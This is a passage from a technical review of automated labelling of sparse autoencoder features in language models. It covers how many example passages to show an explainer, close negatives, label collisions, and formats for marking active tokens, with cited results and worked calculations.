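Paulo and colleagues got median fuzzing scores of 0.73, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.75 with 10, 20, 40 and 60 passages in the prompt. The rise from 10 to 40 is probably real, though small. The rule for choosing passages seems to have a similarly small effect, since ten passages from across the range did as well on fuzzing as 40 of the strongest.

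They conclude that the benefit seems to saturate, at least with their explainer. The evidence for a plateau is weaker than it looks. Scores rose by about 0.015 with each doubling of the number of passages, up to 40. At that rate, 60 passages would have given a score of nearly 0.77. The observed score of 0.75 is about 0.02 lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

A second test found no plateau at similar numbers of examples. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, gave an explainer 5, 15 or 50 of the most strongly activating passages for each of 1,000 neurons and 1,000 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. They scored the labels in several ways. For "clarity", a language model writes texts to fit the label, and the score measures how well the feature's activations separate these texts from natural ones. "Responsiveness" measures how well the activations separate natural passages that match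 the label from natural passages that don't. The third column is purity, as defined earlier. In each cell, the first number is for neurons and the second for SAE features.

| Passages | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.77 | 0.59 / 0.67 |
| 15 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.61 / 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.69 / 0.60 | 0.77 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.71 |

All six series rise at both steps. The gains are even smaller than they appear, because clarity and responsiveness use the Gini coefficient, $|2 \cdot \text{AUROC} - 1|$, which doubles every difference in AUROC. A rise in clarity from 0.56 to 0.60 corresponds to a rise in AUROC from 0.78 to 0.80, with ten times as many passages. A fourth score, for the feature's effect on the model's output, did not improve. This is unsurprising, because additional passages show the explainer more of what activates the feature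 but not how the feature affects the output.

A simple calculation shows why returns should diminish. Suppose that some minority use, such as "Buffy" for the buffer feature, makes up a share $p$ of a feature's activating passages. The chance that $k$ random passages include no example of it is $(1-p)^k$:

| Share of activating passages | 10 shown | 20 shown | 40 shown | 60 shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
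| 10% | 35% | 12% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 13% | 5% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 45% | 30% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 55% |

If the label leaves out that use, the scorer will wrongly reject at most a share $p$ of the activating passages, which lowers balanced accuracy by at most $p/2$. The expected loss is therefore at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,(1-p)^k.$$

For a use with a 10% share, this falls from 0.017 with ten passages to 0.001 with 40, and for a 5% share, from 0.015 to 0.003. Two or three such uses per feature would explain the whole observed gain of 0.03. Going from 40 passages to 60 recovers at most about 0.002 for a use of any size, which is too little to detect in a median over 500 features.

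So the score levels off well before the passages shown to the explainer cover everything the feature does. A use with a 1% share will be absent from forty passages two times out of three, and leaving it out of the label lowers balanced accuracy by at most 0.005. That is acceptable for most purposes, but it matters if the rare use is the interesting one, for instance if a feature that mostly marks ordinary chemistry is also active on instructions for making a weapon.

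Adding more activating passages also won't reveal that a label is too broad, though it can reveal that one is too narrow. Puri and colleagues describe a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that was labelled "belt". Every further activating passage will contain that word and appear to confirm the label. To find the error, the explainer would need to see that the feature stays inactive on a passage about a leather belt.

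### Would stronger explainers use more?

Sixty passages of 32 tokens total fewer than 2,000 tokens, so prompt length was not the constraint. For a 95% chance of including a use that makes up 1% of a feature's activating examples, the software would need about 300 random passages, or 9,600 tokens. Current models can easily read that much, although longer prompts cost more.

Whether newer models would write better labels from more passages is an open question. Paulo and colleagues tested at most 60 passages, with a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024, and Puri and colleagues tested at most 50. Two pipelines published in November 2026 show fewer, with 20 passages in one and up to 30 in the other.

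A better explainer would probably help somewhat. The food feature's weaker passages contained a pattern that the explainer missed, and a better one might have gained the benefits of broad sampling without producing a vague label. But the label's format also limits improvement, because a short description would reasonably leave out a use with a 1% share even if the explainer detected it.

### How long each passage should be

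Paulo and colleagues tried three passage lengths and reported no significant effect on the scores. But embedding scores, which moved the most, varied more than chance would explain, with medians from 0.65 to 0.70. If the test passages changed length along with the examples, this may be because an embedding summarises a whole passage, so the share that matches the label depends on how much other text surrounds the active tokens.

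The position of the active token may matter as much as the length of the passage. The subject model reads from left to right, so only the text up to and including a token can affect the feature's activation there. In the standard set-up, the active token can be anywhere in the 32-token passage, so if all positions are equally likely, on average only about 15 of the other tokens could have influenced the activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* instead ends the passage at the active token and includes up to 32 tokens before it, which roughly doubles the relevant context for the same length. Text after the active token can still help the explainer, because some features help the subject model predict what comes next, and the continuation can show this.

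Short passages don't work for features that depend on distant text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, cut each passage to the active token and the ten tokens on either side, and found that many features no longer activated on their own examples. An explainer shown only the shortened passage has to find a pattern in text that wouldn't have activated the feature.

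Paulo and colleagues found that the share of features that were never active fell from 15% to 5% when the subject model read text in stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, instead of 256. Up to a tenth of the features may therefore need more than 256 tokens of context to activate, and 32-token passages are unlikely to show why. They left such features for future work, since longer passages would mean either fewer examples or a more capable and expensive explainer. Their finding that length makes little difference therefore applies to features that were active in fairly short contexts.

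### Which corpus, and features that are rarely active

For features that are active often enough to label, the choice of corpus has little effect on average scores. Replacing general web text with the Pile raised median detection from 0.74 to 0.76 and median embedding from 0.67 to 0.69, but both differences could be due to chance. Van der Ben and colleagues found average detection scores between 0.66 and 0.69 on four corpora, including Wikipedia and computer code, for Pythia features active in all four.

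The corpus has a much larger effect on how many features can get a label at all. The explainer and the scorer together need 140 activating passages, so a feature with fewer than about 200 activations is hard to label and test properly. Switching to the Pile cuts the share of such features from 30% to 15%, which gives nearly 20,000 more of the SAE's 131,072 features enough activations to label and test.

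A larger corpus helps in the same way. Collecting 140 activating passages for a feature active on a fraction $f$ of tokens takes roughly $140/f$ tokens. At the average rate of 4 in 10,000, that is 350,000 tokens. For a feature active once in a million tokens, it is 140 million, or 14 times the corpus that Paulo and colleagues used. The only extra computation is running the subject model and the SAE over the additional text, because the explainer's prompt stays the same length.

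The features most affected are the rare ones, as the counts from van der Ben and colleagues show. These are the numbers of features with at least one activating passage, or with ten, in samples of 320,000 tokens from each corpus:

| Model and requirement | Pile | C4 | Wikipedia | Code | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, at least one | 258 | 236 | 215 | 223 | 190 |
| Pythia-160M, ten | 143 | 134 | 131 | 133 | 121 |
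| Apertus-8B, at least one | 244 | 244 | 234 | 221 | 189 |
| Apertus-8B, ten | 130 | 130 | 128 | 128 | 128 |

Of the 130 Apertus features that reached ten passages in any corpus, 128 did so in all four. When only one passage was required, 189 of 264 features appeared in all four, so the choice of corpus matters mainly for less frequent features.

In wider SAEs, a larger share of features activate rarely. About 10% of the features in a 16,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B had fewer than 200 activations on web text, compared with 30% in the 131,072-feature SAE. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE learned more features specific to its training data. Tian and colleagues kept only features that activated on at least 15 passages in 2 million tokens and still activated on at least 90% of those passages after they were shortened. Together, the two filters removed 51% of features from SAEs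 with about 65,000 features and 79% from those with a million. Published labelling results therefore describe the features that activate more often, which can be a minority in a very wide SAE.

### Features that stay silent on matching text

Selection rules are based on the assumption that well-chosen activating passages show what a feature responds to. Tian and colleagues tested a related assumption, that the feature will also be active on new text of the same kind. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that this happens.

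GPT-4.1-mini read 15 passages for each feature and wrote ten similar texts. Ten of the passages were those with the strongest activations, and the other five were drawn at random, with stronger activations more likely to be picked. Sensitivity was the share of the new texts that activated the feature. The prompt did not include the feature's label. In preliminary trials, adding the label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were too general. This is direct evidence that a label can leave out information the passages contain.

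Most features had high sensitivity. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. But of 1,347 features with labels scoring 0.9 or more in one of the million-feature SAEs, 82 were active on half of the matching texts or fewer, and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer. To check that the generated texts matched, annotators compared them with a feature's real passages without knowing which kind they were looking at. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

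One known cause is feature absorption. For example, a mathematics feature can be inactive on passages about algebra because a more specific algebra feature is active there instead. The label "mathematics" fits every activating passage, whichever selection rule is used, but it wrongly implies that the feature is active on algebra. Random negatives rarely reveal this mistake.

The results are less informative about weak activations. Tian and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a success and left activation strength to future work. Their examples also tended to be strong activations. The high averages show that text resembling a feature's strong examples usually activates it to some degree, but they don't show that its weak activations belong to the same concept. On GPT-2, EleutherAI found that weak activations tended to be less related to what the feature seemed to represent, especially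 in SAEs with fewer features. The food feature is a counterexample, since most of its weaker passages could also be recognised using a label written from its strongest ones.

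## Adding examples where the feature is inactive

As the "belt" example showed, more activating passages can't reveal that a label is too broad, because if a label fits all 40 passages in the prompt, so does every broader label, up to "any English text". The direct remedy is to add passages where the feature is inactive.

Even without inactive examples, an explainer can sometimes reject an overly broad label by noticing what the activating examples have in common. Suppose a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and one "stop" in ten follows those words. If the feature responded to every "stop", the chance that 40 random examples would all contain "don't" or "won't" is $0.1^{40}$, effectively zero. An explainer that notices the shared words should therefore reject the broad label. This works less well when the feature is inactive on only a small part of the broader category.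 In the earlier example of a mathematics feature that is inactive on algebra, suppose algebra makes up 5% of mathematical text. Forty random mathematical passages would have a 13% chance of containing no algebra. The explainer would also have to notice a missing topic, which is harder than noticing a repeated word.

### The "stop" feature

The "stop" example comes from a 2023 paper. As *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) recounts it, the feature was active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but a label covering every "stop" still got a high score. In EleutherAI's version, the words before "stop" are "don't" and "won't". Several labels fit that version's activating examples, and each wrong one needs a different passage to rule it out:

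| Label | Fits "don't stop" and "won't stop"? | Passage that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | Yes | "the next bus stop" (inactive) |
| "Stop" after any negative word | Yes | "never stop learning" (inactive) |
| Any verb after "don't" or "won't" | Yes | "won't eat breakfast" (inactive) |
| Refusing to give up | Yes | "kept going until dawn" (inactive) |
| "Stop" after "don't" | Only the first | "won't stop raining" (active) |
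| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | Yes | None |

An inactive passage about frozen pizzas rules out none of them.

Precision and recall measure the two kinds of error. Precision is the share of the passages fitting the label on which the feature is active. Recall is the share of the activating passages that fit the label. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 passages containing "stop", of which 50 have it after "don't", 50 after "won't" and 900 after something else. (These counts are invented.) Then

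$$\text{"stop"}: \quad \text{precision} = \frac{100}{1000} = 0.10, \quad \text{recall} = \frac{100}{100} = 1,$$

$$\text{"stop" after "don't"}: \quad \text{precision} = \frac{50}{50} = 1, \quad \text{recall} = \frac{50}{100} = 0.5.$$

Someone who used the broad label to find activating passages would be wrong nine times out of ten. Whether the detection score reflects this depends on the negatives. Suppose that one random passage in 500 contains "stop", that every close negative contains it, and that the scorer applies each label perfectly. The balanced accuracies are then:

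| Label | Random negatives | Close negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 1 |

The broad label scores almost as well as the correct one when the negatives are random, but no better than chance when they are close. In a mixed test where a share $c$ of the negatives contain "stop", it scores $1 - c/2$, so it beats the narrow label unless more than half the negatives are close. The right mix depends on how the label will be used, and scores from tests with different mixes aren't comparable.

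Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random negatives can't show whether a feature responds to a token everywhere or only in certain contexts. Simulation has the same weakness because, as EleutherAI points out, a simulating model could predict activity on every "stop" and still get a high correlation, even if the feature responds to the word only in some contexts.

Measuring precision over a whole corpus would avoid the problem, but a language model would have to judge every passage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* instead used labels made of short word sequences with wildcards, which take less compute to check. These labels can express much less than English, and the paper left measuring the precision of English labels to future work.

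Public databases contain some overly broad labels. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains an explainer on comparisons between better and worse labels, describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label didn't activate the feature. The paper's explainer linked the feature to Dart, a programming language, and texts written from the new label activated it strongly. Random negatives would probably not have revealed the error, because few random passages are about web development.

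### Finding close negatives

The software can find close negatives by text similarity. It embeds the passages, as in embedding scoring, and picks the inactive ones nearest to the activating ones. For the Dart feature, this should return tutorials for other programming languages, which is what the explainer needs. The method is less suited to the "stop" feature because embeddings capture topic better than grammar. The nearest neighbours of "the dog won't stop barking" may be passages about dogs. When a feature depends on a particular word, a plain text search for that word would be simpler and probably better.

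Another way is to start from similar features. SAEs often split one concept among several features whose decoder directions are close together, as measured by

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}.$$

For feature $i$, the software finds the features $j$ with the highest cosine similarity to $i$ and collects passages on which $j$ is active and $i$ is not. These passages should be close to what a correct label for $i$ describes, but not fit it. The method needs no embedding model because the pipeline has already recorded every feature's activations.

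Decoder similarity can be misleading for a small group of features. In the middle layers of the ten models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 70% to 99.9% of the variation in activity lies along a single direction. Each SAE has between 38 and 106 features, about 1% of the active ones, whose decoder directions point partly along that direction. If two of these features each have a cosine of 0.5 with it and nothing else in common, their cosine with each other is 0.25, compared with the 0.02 or so typical of unrelated directions.

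A pipeline can also collect negatives by testing a draft label. The explainer writes the draft, the scorer applies it to inactive passages, and the passages it wrongly accepts go back to the explainer. These negatives show the explainer where the draft is wrong, but finding them among random passages is slow. With the draft "stop", the scorer would read about 500 passages for each mistake. Ranking passages by their similarity to the draft would narrow the search. Alternatively, a language model can write texts that fit the draft, and the pipeline can keep those that leave the feature inactive, as happened by accident with the Dart feature. Agents such as the one in *SAGE* (2025) design tests of this sort themselves.

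Small edits to activating passages could produce the inactive examples that most closely resemble active ones. EleutherAI suggested replacing the active tokens with synonyms, or having a language model rewrite the words around them. If a feature is active on "stop" in "don't stop", changing the phrase to "don't pause" tests whether the feature depends on that word, and changing it to "please stop" tests whether it depends on the context. Researchers then have to run the subject model on the edited text to check that the feature is inactive, because some edits may leave it active.

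### Close negatives in the test

Close negatives can go into the test or the explainer's prompt. In the test, they affect how strictly the label's boundary is scored, but not the label itself. Most of the evidence from language models concerns this use.

In 2024, EleutherAI tested labels written only from activating examples. For each feature, it took the ten features with the nearest decoder directions and used the ten passages that activated each one most strongly as negatives. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to roughly chance, but rose again when the negatives came from more distant neighbours.

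EleutherAI cautioned that similar features are often active on the same passages, and that it had not removed passages on which the labelled feature was active too. Some of the "negatives" were therefore activating examples, which a good label should accept. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the scorer correctly accepts 80% of activating passages and correctly rejects 80% of inactive ones, and a share $m$ of the supposed negatives actually activate the feature. The measured score is then

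$$BA = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.8 + 0.8(1-m) + 0.2\,m\big) = 0.8 - 0.3\,m.$$

If half the negatives were mistaken, the score would fall only to 0.65, and it would reach 0.5 only if all of them were. Unless the overlap was nearly total, many of the labels must also have been too vague to separate a feature from its neighbours. Paulo and colleagues cite a similar result for Llama 3, where a significant fraction of labels could not distinguish highly similar features.

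Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, used similarity to find close negative sentences, which are better at showing that a label is wrong. This stricter evaluation exposed biases in existing labelling methods. The researchers also considered existing labels too broad and too likely to ignore features with several meanings, so they built labels from separate components, which a tree-based explainer refines repeatedly.

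The component format addresses one cause of broad labels. If a single phrase has to cover both "buffer" and "Buffy", the explainer may write a label vague enough to fit both. Separate components can each stay specific, and a counterexample to one doesn't require discarding the other. Ma and colleagues found that both the format and the tree-based explainer improved label quality. That result supports their way of writing labels, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of showing an explainer close negatives.

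Other groups have also proposed more structured labels. EleutherAI sketched a grammar in which a label names a token and, optionally, its context, as in "the token pizza in the context of crust". A slot for context would make the explainer choose whether to give a context for "stop". Boggust, Ren and colleagues developed a structured language for labels in *Semantic Regexes* (2025) because ordinary descriptions were often vague and inconsistent.

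### Labels shared by many features

An accurate label can still fail to identify its feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features. On average, a label left about 2.85 bits of uncertainty about which feature it referred to, the same as choosing among about seven equally likely features.

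These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical automated pipeline. The most common labels mostly concern grammatical number, such as "plural subjects" and "promotes singular verbs", so the collection seems to concentrate on one area of grammar. It also spans two models and many layers. The "plural nouns" features came from 18 layers, and two layers can both represent plural nouns without either label being wrong. McCann expects automated labels to be duplicated at least as often, but hasn't measured this. The hand-written labels averaged three words, while those of Paulo and colleagues often run to twenty or more. Exact duplicates should be rarer among long labels, although differently worded labels can be just as poor at distinguishing their features.

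Some annotators' notes suggest that short labels discard useful detail. Features labelled "plural nouns" had notes such as "algebra contexts" and "multiple languages". Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had hedges such as "mostly" or "except".

Ordinary detection scores barely reflect this problem. An average feature is active on 4 in 10,000 tokens, so it is active in at most 1.3% of random 32-token passages. A test with 100 random negatives therefore contains about one passage that activates any given neighbour. A label that wrongly accepted every such passage would lose less than 0.01 in balanced accuracy.

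McCann proposes a discrimination score to measure the problem directly. For a feature $f$, the software finds the $k$ features most often active on the same text. For each such neighbour $g$, it draws a passage $t^+$ that activates $f$ but not $g$, and a passage $t^-$ that activates $g$ but not $f$. A scorer $J$ uses the label to estimate how likely $f$ is to be active on each, and the score is the share of pairs it ranks correctly:

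$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big(J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big).$$

A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. Every passage activates exactly one of the two features, so the score avoids the overlap that made EleutherAI's result hard to interpret. McCann suggests using eight neighbours with four pairs each, and estimates that this takes about 32 times as much computation as a detection score. However, it requires only 64 passage judgements per label, fewer than the 200 that Paulo and colleagues used for detection. The score looks practical to compute, but McCann has not yet tested it.

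McCann's alternative, which takes less compute, divides the detection score by the number of features with the same label. This seems less useful because it would divide the score of a correct "plural nouns" label by 101, and an explainer could avoid the penalty by changing one word.

### Negatives in the explainer's prompt

Including inactive examples in the prompt can change the label a model writes. EleutherAI's delphi library has a "contrastive explainer" that includes them to discourage labels that also fit text on which the feature is inactive. In the documentation's example settings, the prompt contains up to 15 activating passages and up to five inactive ones, which the software selects by text similarity. The documentation doesn't include any measurement of how much this improves the labels.

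Five negatives could be enough if they are close. If half of the close negatives would expose a label's error, five of them have a $1 - 0.5^5$, or 97%, chance of including at least one that does. If the negatives are random and one in 500 contains "stop", five have a 1% chance of exposing the broad "stop" label, and 100 have an 18% chance.

The clearest comparison comes from image models, and its results are less favourable to close negatives than this arithmetic. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, labelled features of models that process pictures of synthetic faces, tissue samples and satellite views. They tried several kinds of negative in the explainer's prompt:

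- none;
- random images with low activation;
- the nearest real images to a version of the example with the concept reduced, found in two ways;
- counterfactuals, for which an image generator drew pairs meant to differ only in the concept.

GPT-4.1 then used each label to classify up to 100 active and 100 inactive images. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, as a percentage. Random guessing would score 50.

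| Negatives shown | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest real images (two methods) | 58.6 / 59.7 | 58.7 / 59.0 | 64.1 / 63.4 | 61.7 / 61.8 |
| Counterfactual | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Meissen and colleagues estimate that a difference must reach 0.5 to 0.9 points, depending on the dataset, to be distinguishable from the noise of redrawing the test images. Random negatives helped by more than this on every dataset except tissue samples, where the gain was only 0.6 points. On the same images of faces, Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, gained 14 points, while GPT-4.1 gained 4. Negatives may therefore matter more for weaker explainers, though a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

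Using the nearest real images as negatives made GPT-4.1's labels 2.3 to 5.6 points worse than using no negatives. On faces, precision and recall both fell by about two to three points, whereas precision should have risen if the labels had only become too narrow. The explainer seems to have picked the wrong difference between the examples and the negatives. Meissen and colleagues suggest that real images differing only in the relevant concept are rare, so a close negative usually differs from the example in other ways too.

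Counterfactuals beat random negatives only on faces, and only with GPT-4.1. Meissen and colleagues attribute the gain to concepts that are local and easy to remove, such as glasses or a hat. On tissue and satellite images, counterfactuals did worse than using no negatives. Many concepts in these images are global, such as "open water", and removing them means replacing most of the picture.

The same distinction probably applies to text. For a feature tied to a word and its immediate context, like the "stop" feature, changing one word gives a clean counterfactual. A feature for legal prose or a sarcastic tone can't be removed with such a small edit, and rewriting the passage would change many other things that might distract the explainer. A mixture of random and close negatives seems a sensible default, with edited passages added for features that depend on particular words. The test should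 use new negatives of both kinds, because a test with only the kind used in the prompt would favour labels written with that kind, just as broad sampling has an advantage on a test with the same mix of activation strengths.

Close negatives can't produce a good label if the boundary between two features is arbitrary, as it was for the "sta" features that Kim and colleagues describe. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains that an SAE can contain such pairs because nothing limits how similar its features may be. Two features can therefore each be interpretable without being clearly distinct. An explainer shown passages from both may then invent a difference or fill the label with exceptions.

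Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test could help distinguish this fault from a bad label. If the odd passage came from the neighbouring feature rather than random text, and neither people nor models could pick it out, a better label probably wouldn't help.

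## How active tokens are marked and what else the prompt contains

After choosing passages, the software has to show the explainer which tokens the feature is active on. The marking format affects how long the prompt is and how easily the explainer can follow the text.

### One passage in three formats

The idiom example in Paulo and colleagues' prompt includes the passage "and he was over the moon to find". The feature is active on three of its eight tokens, with strengths of 5, 6 and 9. In the format that Bills and colleagues used in 2023, each token gets its own line, followed by a tab and its activation:

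```
and     0
he      0
was     0
over    5
the     6
moon    9
to      0
find    0
```

EleutherAI instead kept the text intact and put delimiters around the active tokens:

```
and he was <<over the moon>> to find
```

The main set-up of Paulo and colleagues adds the strengths after the passage:

```
and he was <<over the moon>> to find
Activations: ("over", 5), (" the", 6), (" moon", 9)
```

In the list, every token of text also needs a tab, a number and a line break, so the list is four times as long as the passage. Delimiters add about two tokens for each unbroken run of active tokens. Listing the strengths adds roughly six more for each active token, counting brackets, quotation marks and commas. For a passage of $T$ tokens, with $a$ active tokens in $g$ runs, the lengths are about

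$$\text{list: } 4T, \qquad \text{delimiters: } T+2g, \qquad \text{delimiters and strengths: } T+2g+6a.$$

The passage above takes 32, 10 and 28 tokens in the three formats. A 32-token passage with three active tokens would take 128, 34 and 52, and 40 such passages would take about 5,100, 1,400 and 2,100. The third format becomes as long as the list when about half the tokens are active, which is rare for SAE features but not for neurons.

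The delimited passage still reads as a sentence, but in the list the explainer has to piece the idiom together from three lines with numbers in between.

### How much the format matters

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) were the first to test alternatives to the list, in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. They kept OpenAI's pipeline for labelling neurons of GPT-2 XL and changed only the format. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 served as the explainer, and a version of GPT-3.5 computed the simulation scores. Five of the researchers also rated labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced them.

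| Format | Tokens per prompt | Simulation, GPT-3.5 | Simulation, GPT-4 | Rating, GPT-3.5 | Rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 2,338 | 0.172 | 0.175 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Plain text, then the active tokens | 959 | 0.212 | 0.174 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Delimiters | 886 | 0.189 | 0.174 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Delimiters, then the active tokens | 1,032 | 0.207 | 0.168 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| Delimiters, then tokens with strengths | 1,360 | 0.197 | 0.172 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

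With GPT-3.5, every alternative scored higher than the list on both measures by more than chance would explain, but with GPT-4 no format was clearly better than another.

The simulation test may have been too insensitive to show a difference between formats with GPT-4. People rated GPT-4's labels from the list almost one point higher than GPT-3.5's, yet the two had nearly the same simulation score. The ratings are better evidence, although an average of 4.4 out of 5 leaves little room for another format to score higher. The most likely explanation is that the list causes problems only for weaker explainers. The other formats still have an advantage for capable explainers, because they shorten the prompt by 42% to 62%.

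Transluce's test used a small explainer, GPT-4o-mini, and also favoured delimiters. Choi and colleagues marked active tokens with double curly brackets and compared the resulting labels with labels written from the list. On 2,000 neurons, the delimited format got higher simulation scores from their fine-tuned scorer. They acknowledge that this comparison was not quite fair, because they had trained the scorer on labels written from delimited text. They therefore repeated it, on only 100 neurons, with a general-purpose scorer that had no such training, Llama 3.1 70B, and the delimited format again scored higher.

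Adding the strengths has little effect. In EleutherAI's test bed, it raised the median fuzzing score from 0.75 to 0.76 and the median detection score from 0.73 to 0.74, both within the range of chance, and left the embedding score at 0.68. In Lee and colleagues' test, including strengths in the list of active tokens lowered the average rating of GPT-3.5's labels from 4.20 to 3.84, but hardly changed GPT-4's ratings.

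Including strengths may still be worthwhile when the passages come from the whole activation range. Without them, the explainer can't distinguish a passage that barely activates the feature from one that activates it strongly, and it may stretch the label to cover both. If all the passages come from the top of the range, the strengths are similar and add little information. Paulo and colleagues kept the strengths in their main set-up, which is reasonable, though optional judging by their own figures.

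### Which tokens to mark

A feature can be slightly active on tokens that have little to do with its meaning, so many pipelines mark only tokens above a threshold. One kind of threshold is relative to the passage. If $a_t$ is the activation on token $t$, the software marks the token when

$$a_t \ge \theta \, \max_s a_s,$$

where $\theta$ is a fraction chosen in advance. EleutherAI offers this as an option, mainly for features that are active on many tokens, and used $\theta = 0.7$ in one study of a small classifier.

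The choice of $\theta$ can change what the passage seems to be about. In "over the moon", the highest activation is 9. With $\theta = 0.5$, the cut-off is 4.5 and the whole idiom is marked. With $\theta = 0.6$, the cut-off is 5.4 and only "the moon" is marked. With $\theta = 0.7$, the cut-off is 6.3 and only "moon" is marked, which would fit an astronomy feature just as well, although the explainer still sees the rest of the sentence.

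A relative threshold also marks at least one token in every passage, however weakly the feature activates. Passages with weak and strong activations then look the same, so listing the strengths is most likely to help in this case.

The other kind of threshold is a quantile of the activations. Lee and colleagues marked tokens at or above the 90th percentile. Choi and colleagues also use a quantile, but lower it where necessary so that the prompt shows at least three marked tokens. The neurons they label need some threshold because they have positive or negative activations on practically every token. Without the minimum of three, a strict quantile could leave the explainer with almost no marked tokens. But applying the minimum to each passage separately would be harmful, because a feature that responds to a single word would get two irrelevant marks in each passage.

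Researchers have tested thresholds much less than formats. Using the same threshold in the prompt and in fuzzing is a sensible precaution. If the prompt marks only "moon" but the fuzzing test marks every active token, the scorer may reject correctly marked passages because "over" and "the" don't fit the label.

### Tokens that split words and characters

Tokens often begin or end in the middle of a word. The companion page to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* describes a GPT-2 XL neuron that responds to the token "amy" at the end of words. GPT-4 found this pattern in all four formats that print the active tokens separately. With delimiters alone, it wrote "adjectives related to texture", and the average rating fell from over 4 to 2.6. GPT-4 had presumably processed words like "creamy" as wholes, regardless of where the brackets were. This is only one neuron,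 but it shows that a model given readable text can miss where one token ends and the next begins.

Choi and colleagues give a similar example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. Its passages include English, Russian and Italian text, with words such as "ABLE", "наборов" and "stabilito". One label listed word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "НАБ", and had a simulation score of 0.86. The same explainer wrote another label from this neuron's passages, about stability and reliability, which scored 0.08. Listing the active tokens after the passage helps with such cases, and a plain list is shorter than one with activation strengths.

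Splitting a character is worse, because the explainer can't recover what the text said. Many tokenizers work on bytes, and a Chinese character or an emoji takes several bytes, which may fall into different tokens. Each of these tokens becomes a meaningless symbol when decoded alone. The list format decodes every token separately, so it garbles every split character. Delimiters garble a character only if one is placed inside it, and the software can prevent this by moving the delimiter to the character's edge. Choi and colleagues mention the problem as a limitation of their highlighting.

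Chat models use special tokens to mark the start of the text or of a speaker's turn. Some neurons respond to these tokens, so a correct label has to name them. But a scorer that shares the subject model's tokenizer will process the name as a real marker instead of as part of the label. Choi and colleagues' scorer initially couldn't score such labels, so they added four new tokens to its vocabulary and substituted them for the special tokens in its input.

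### Worked examples

Choi and colleagues took the worked examples for their prompts from 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns that OpenAI designed with known answers. In a test on 1,000 neurons, prompts with one worked example produced higher-scoring labels than prompts with more.

Their usual procedure samples several labels per neuron and keeps the best. They suggest that extra worked examples make these labels more alike, which leaves less to choose from. They point out that this can't be the whole reason, because using one example also worked better when they sampled only one label. The explainer may have imitated the wording or subject matter of the extra examples. The puzzles also have tidy explanations, which most neurons lack.

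The result comes from one small explainer and one score, so it doesn't show that one example is best for other models, but it does suggest that adding examples doesn't reliably improve a prompt. Choi and colleagues also draw the single example at random from the 19 puzzles each time, so that no puzzle can influence every label.

### Showing what the feature promotes

Every format described so far shows what activates a feature. The prompt can also include evidence of how the feature affects the output, usually a list of the tokens that the feature makes more likely.

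Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways of getting such a list. The first, VocabProj, treats the decoder direction $d_i$ as if it were the subject model's final activation vector:

$$w = W_U \,\text{LayerNorm}(d_i).$$

LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. The highest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens the feature promotes, and the lowest to those it suppresses. The explainer receives the top and bottom 50 tokens. The second method, TokenChange, measures the effect directly. It runs the subject model on 32 random prompts, runs it again on the same prompts with the feature held at a high activation, and lists the tokens whose logits changed most on average.

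Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored the labels in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences to fit the label and five unrelated ones, and the label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the subject model wrote text with the feature boosted, and again with each of two random features boosted. A judge then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

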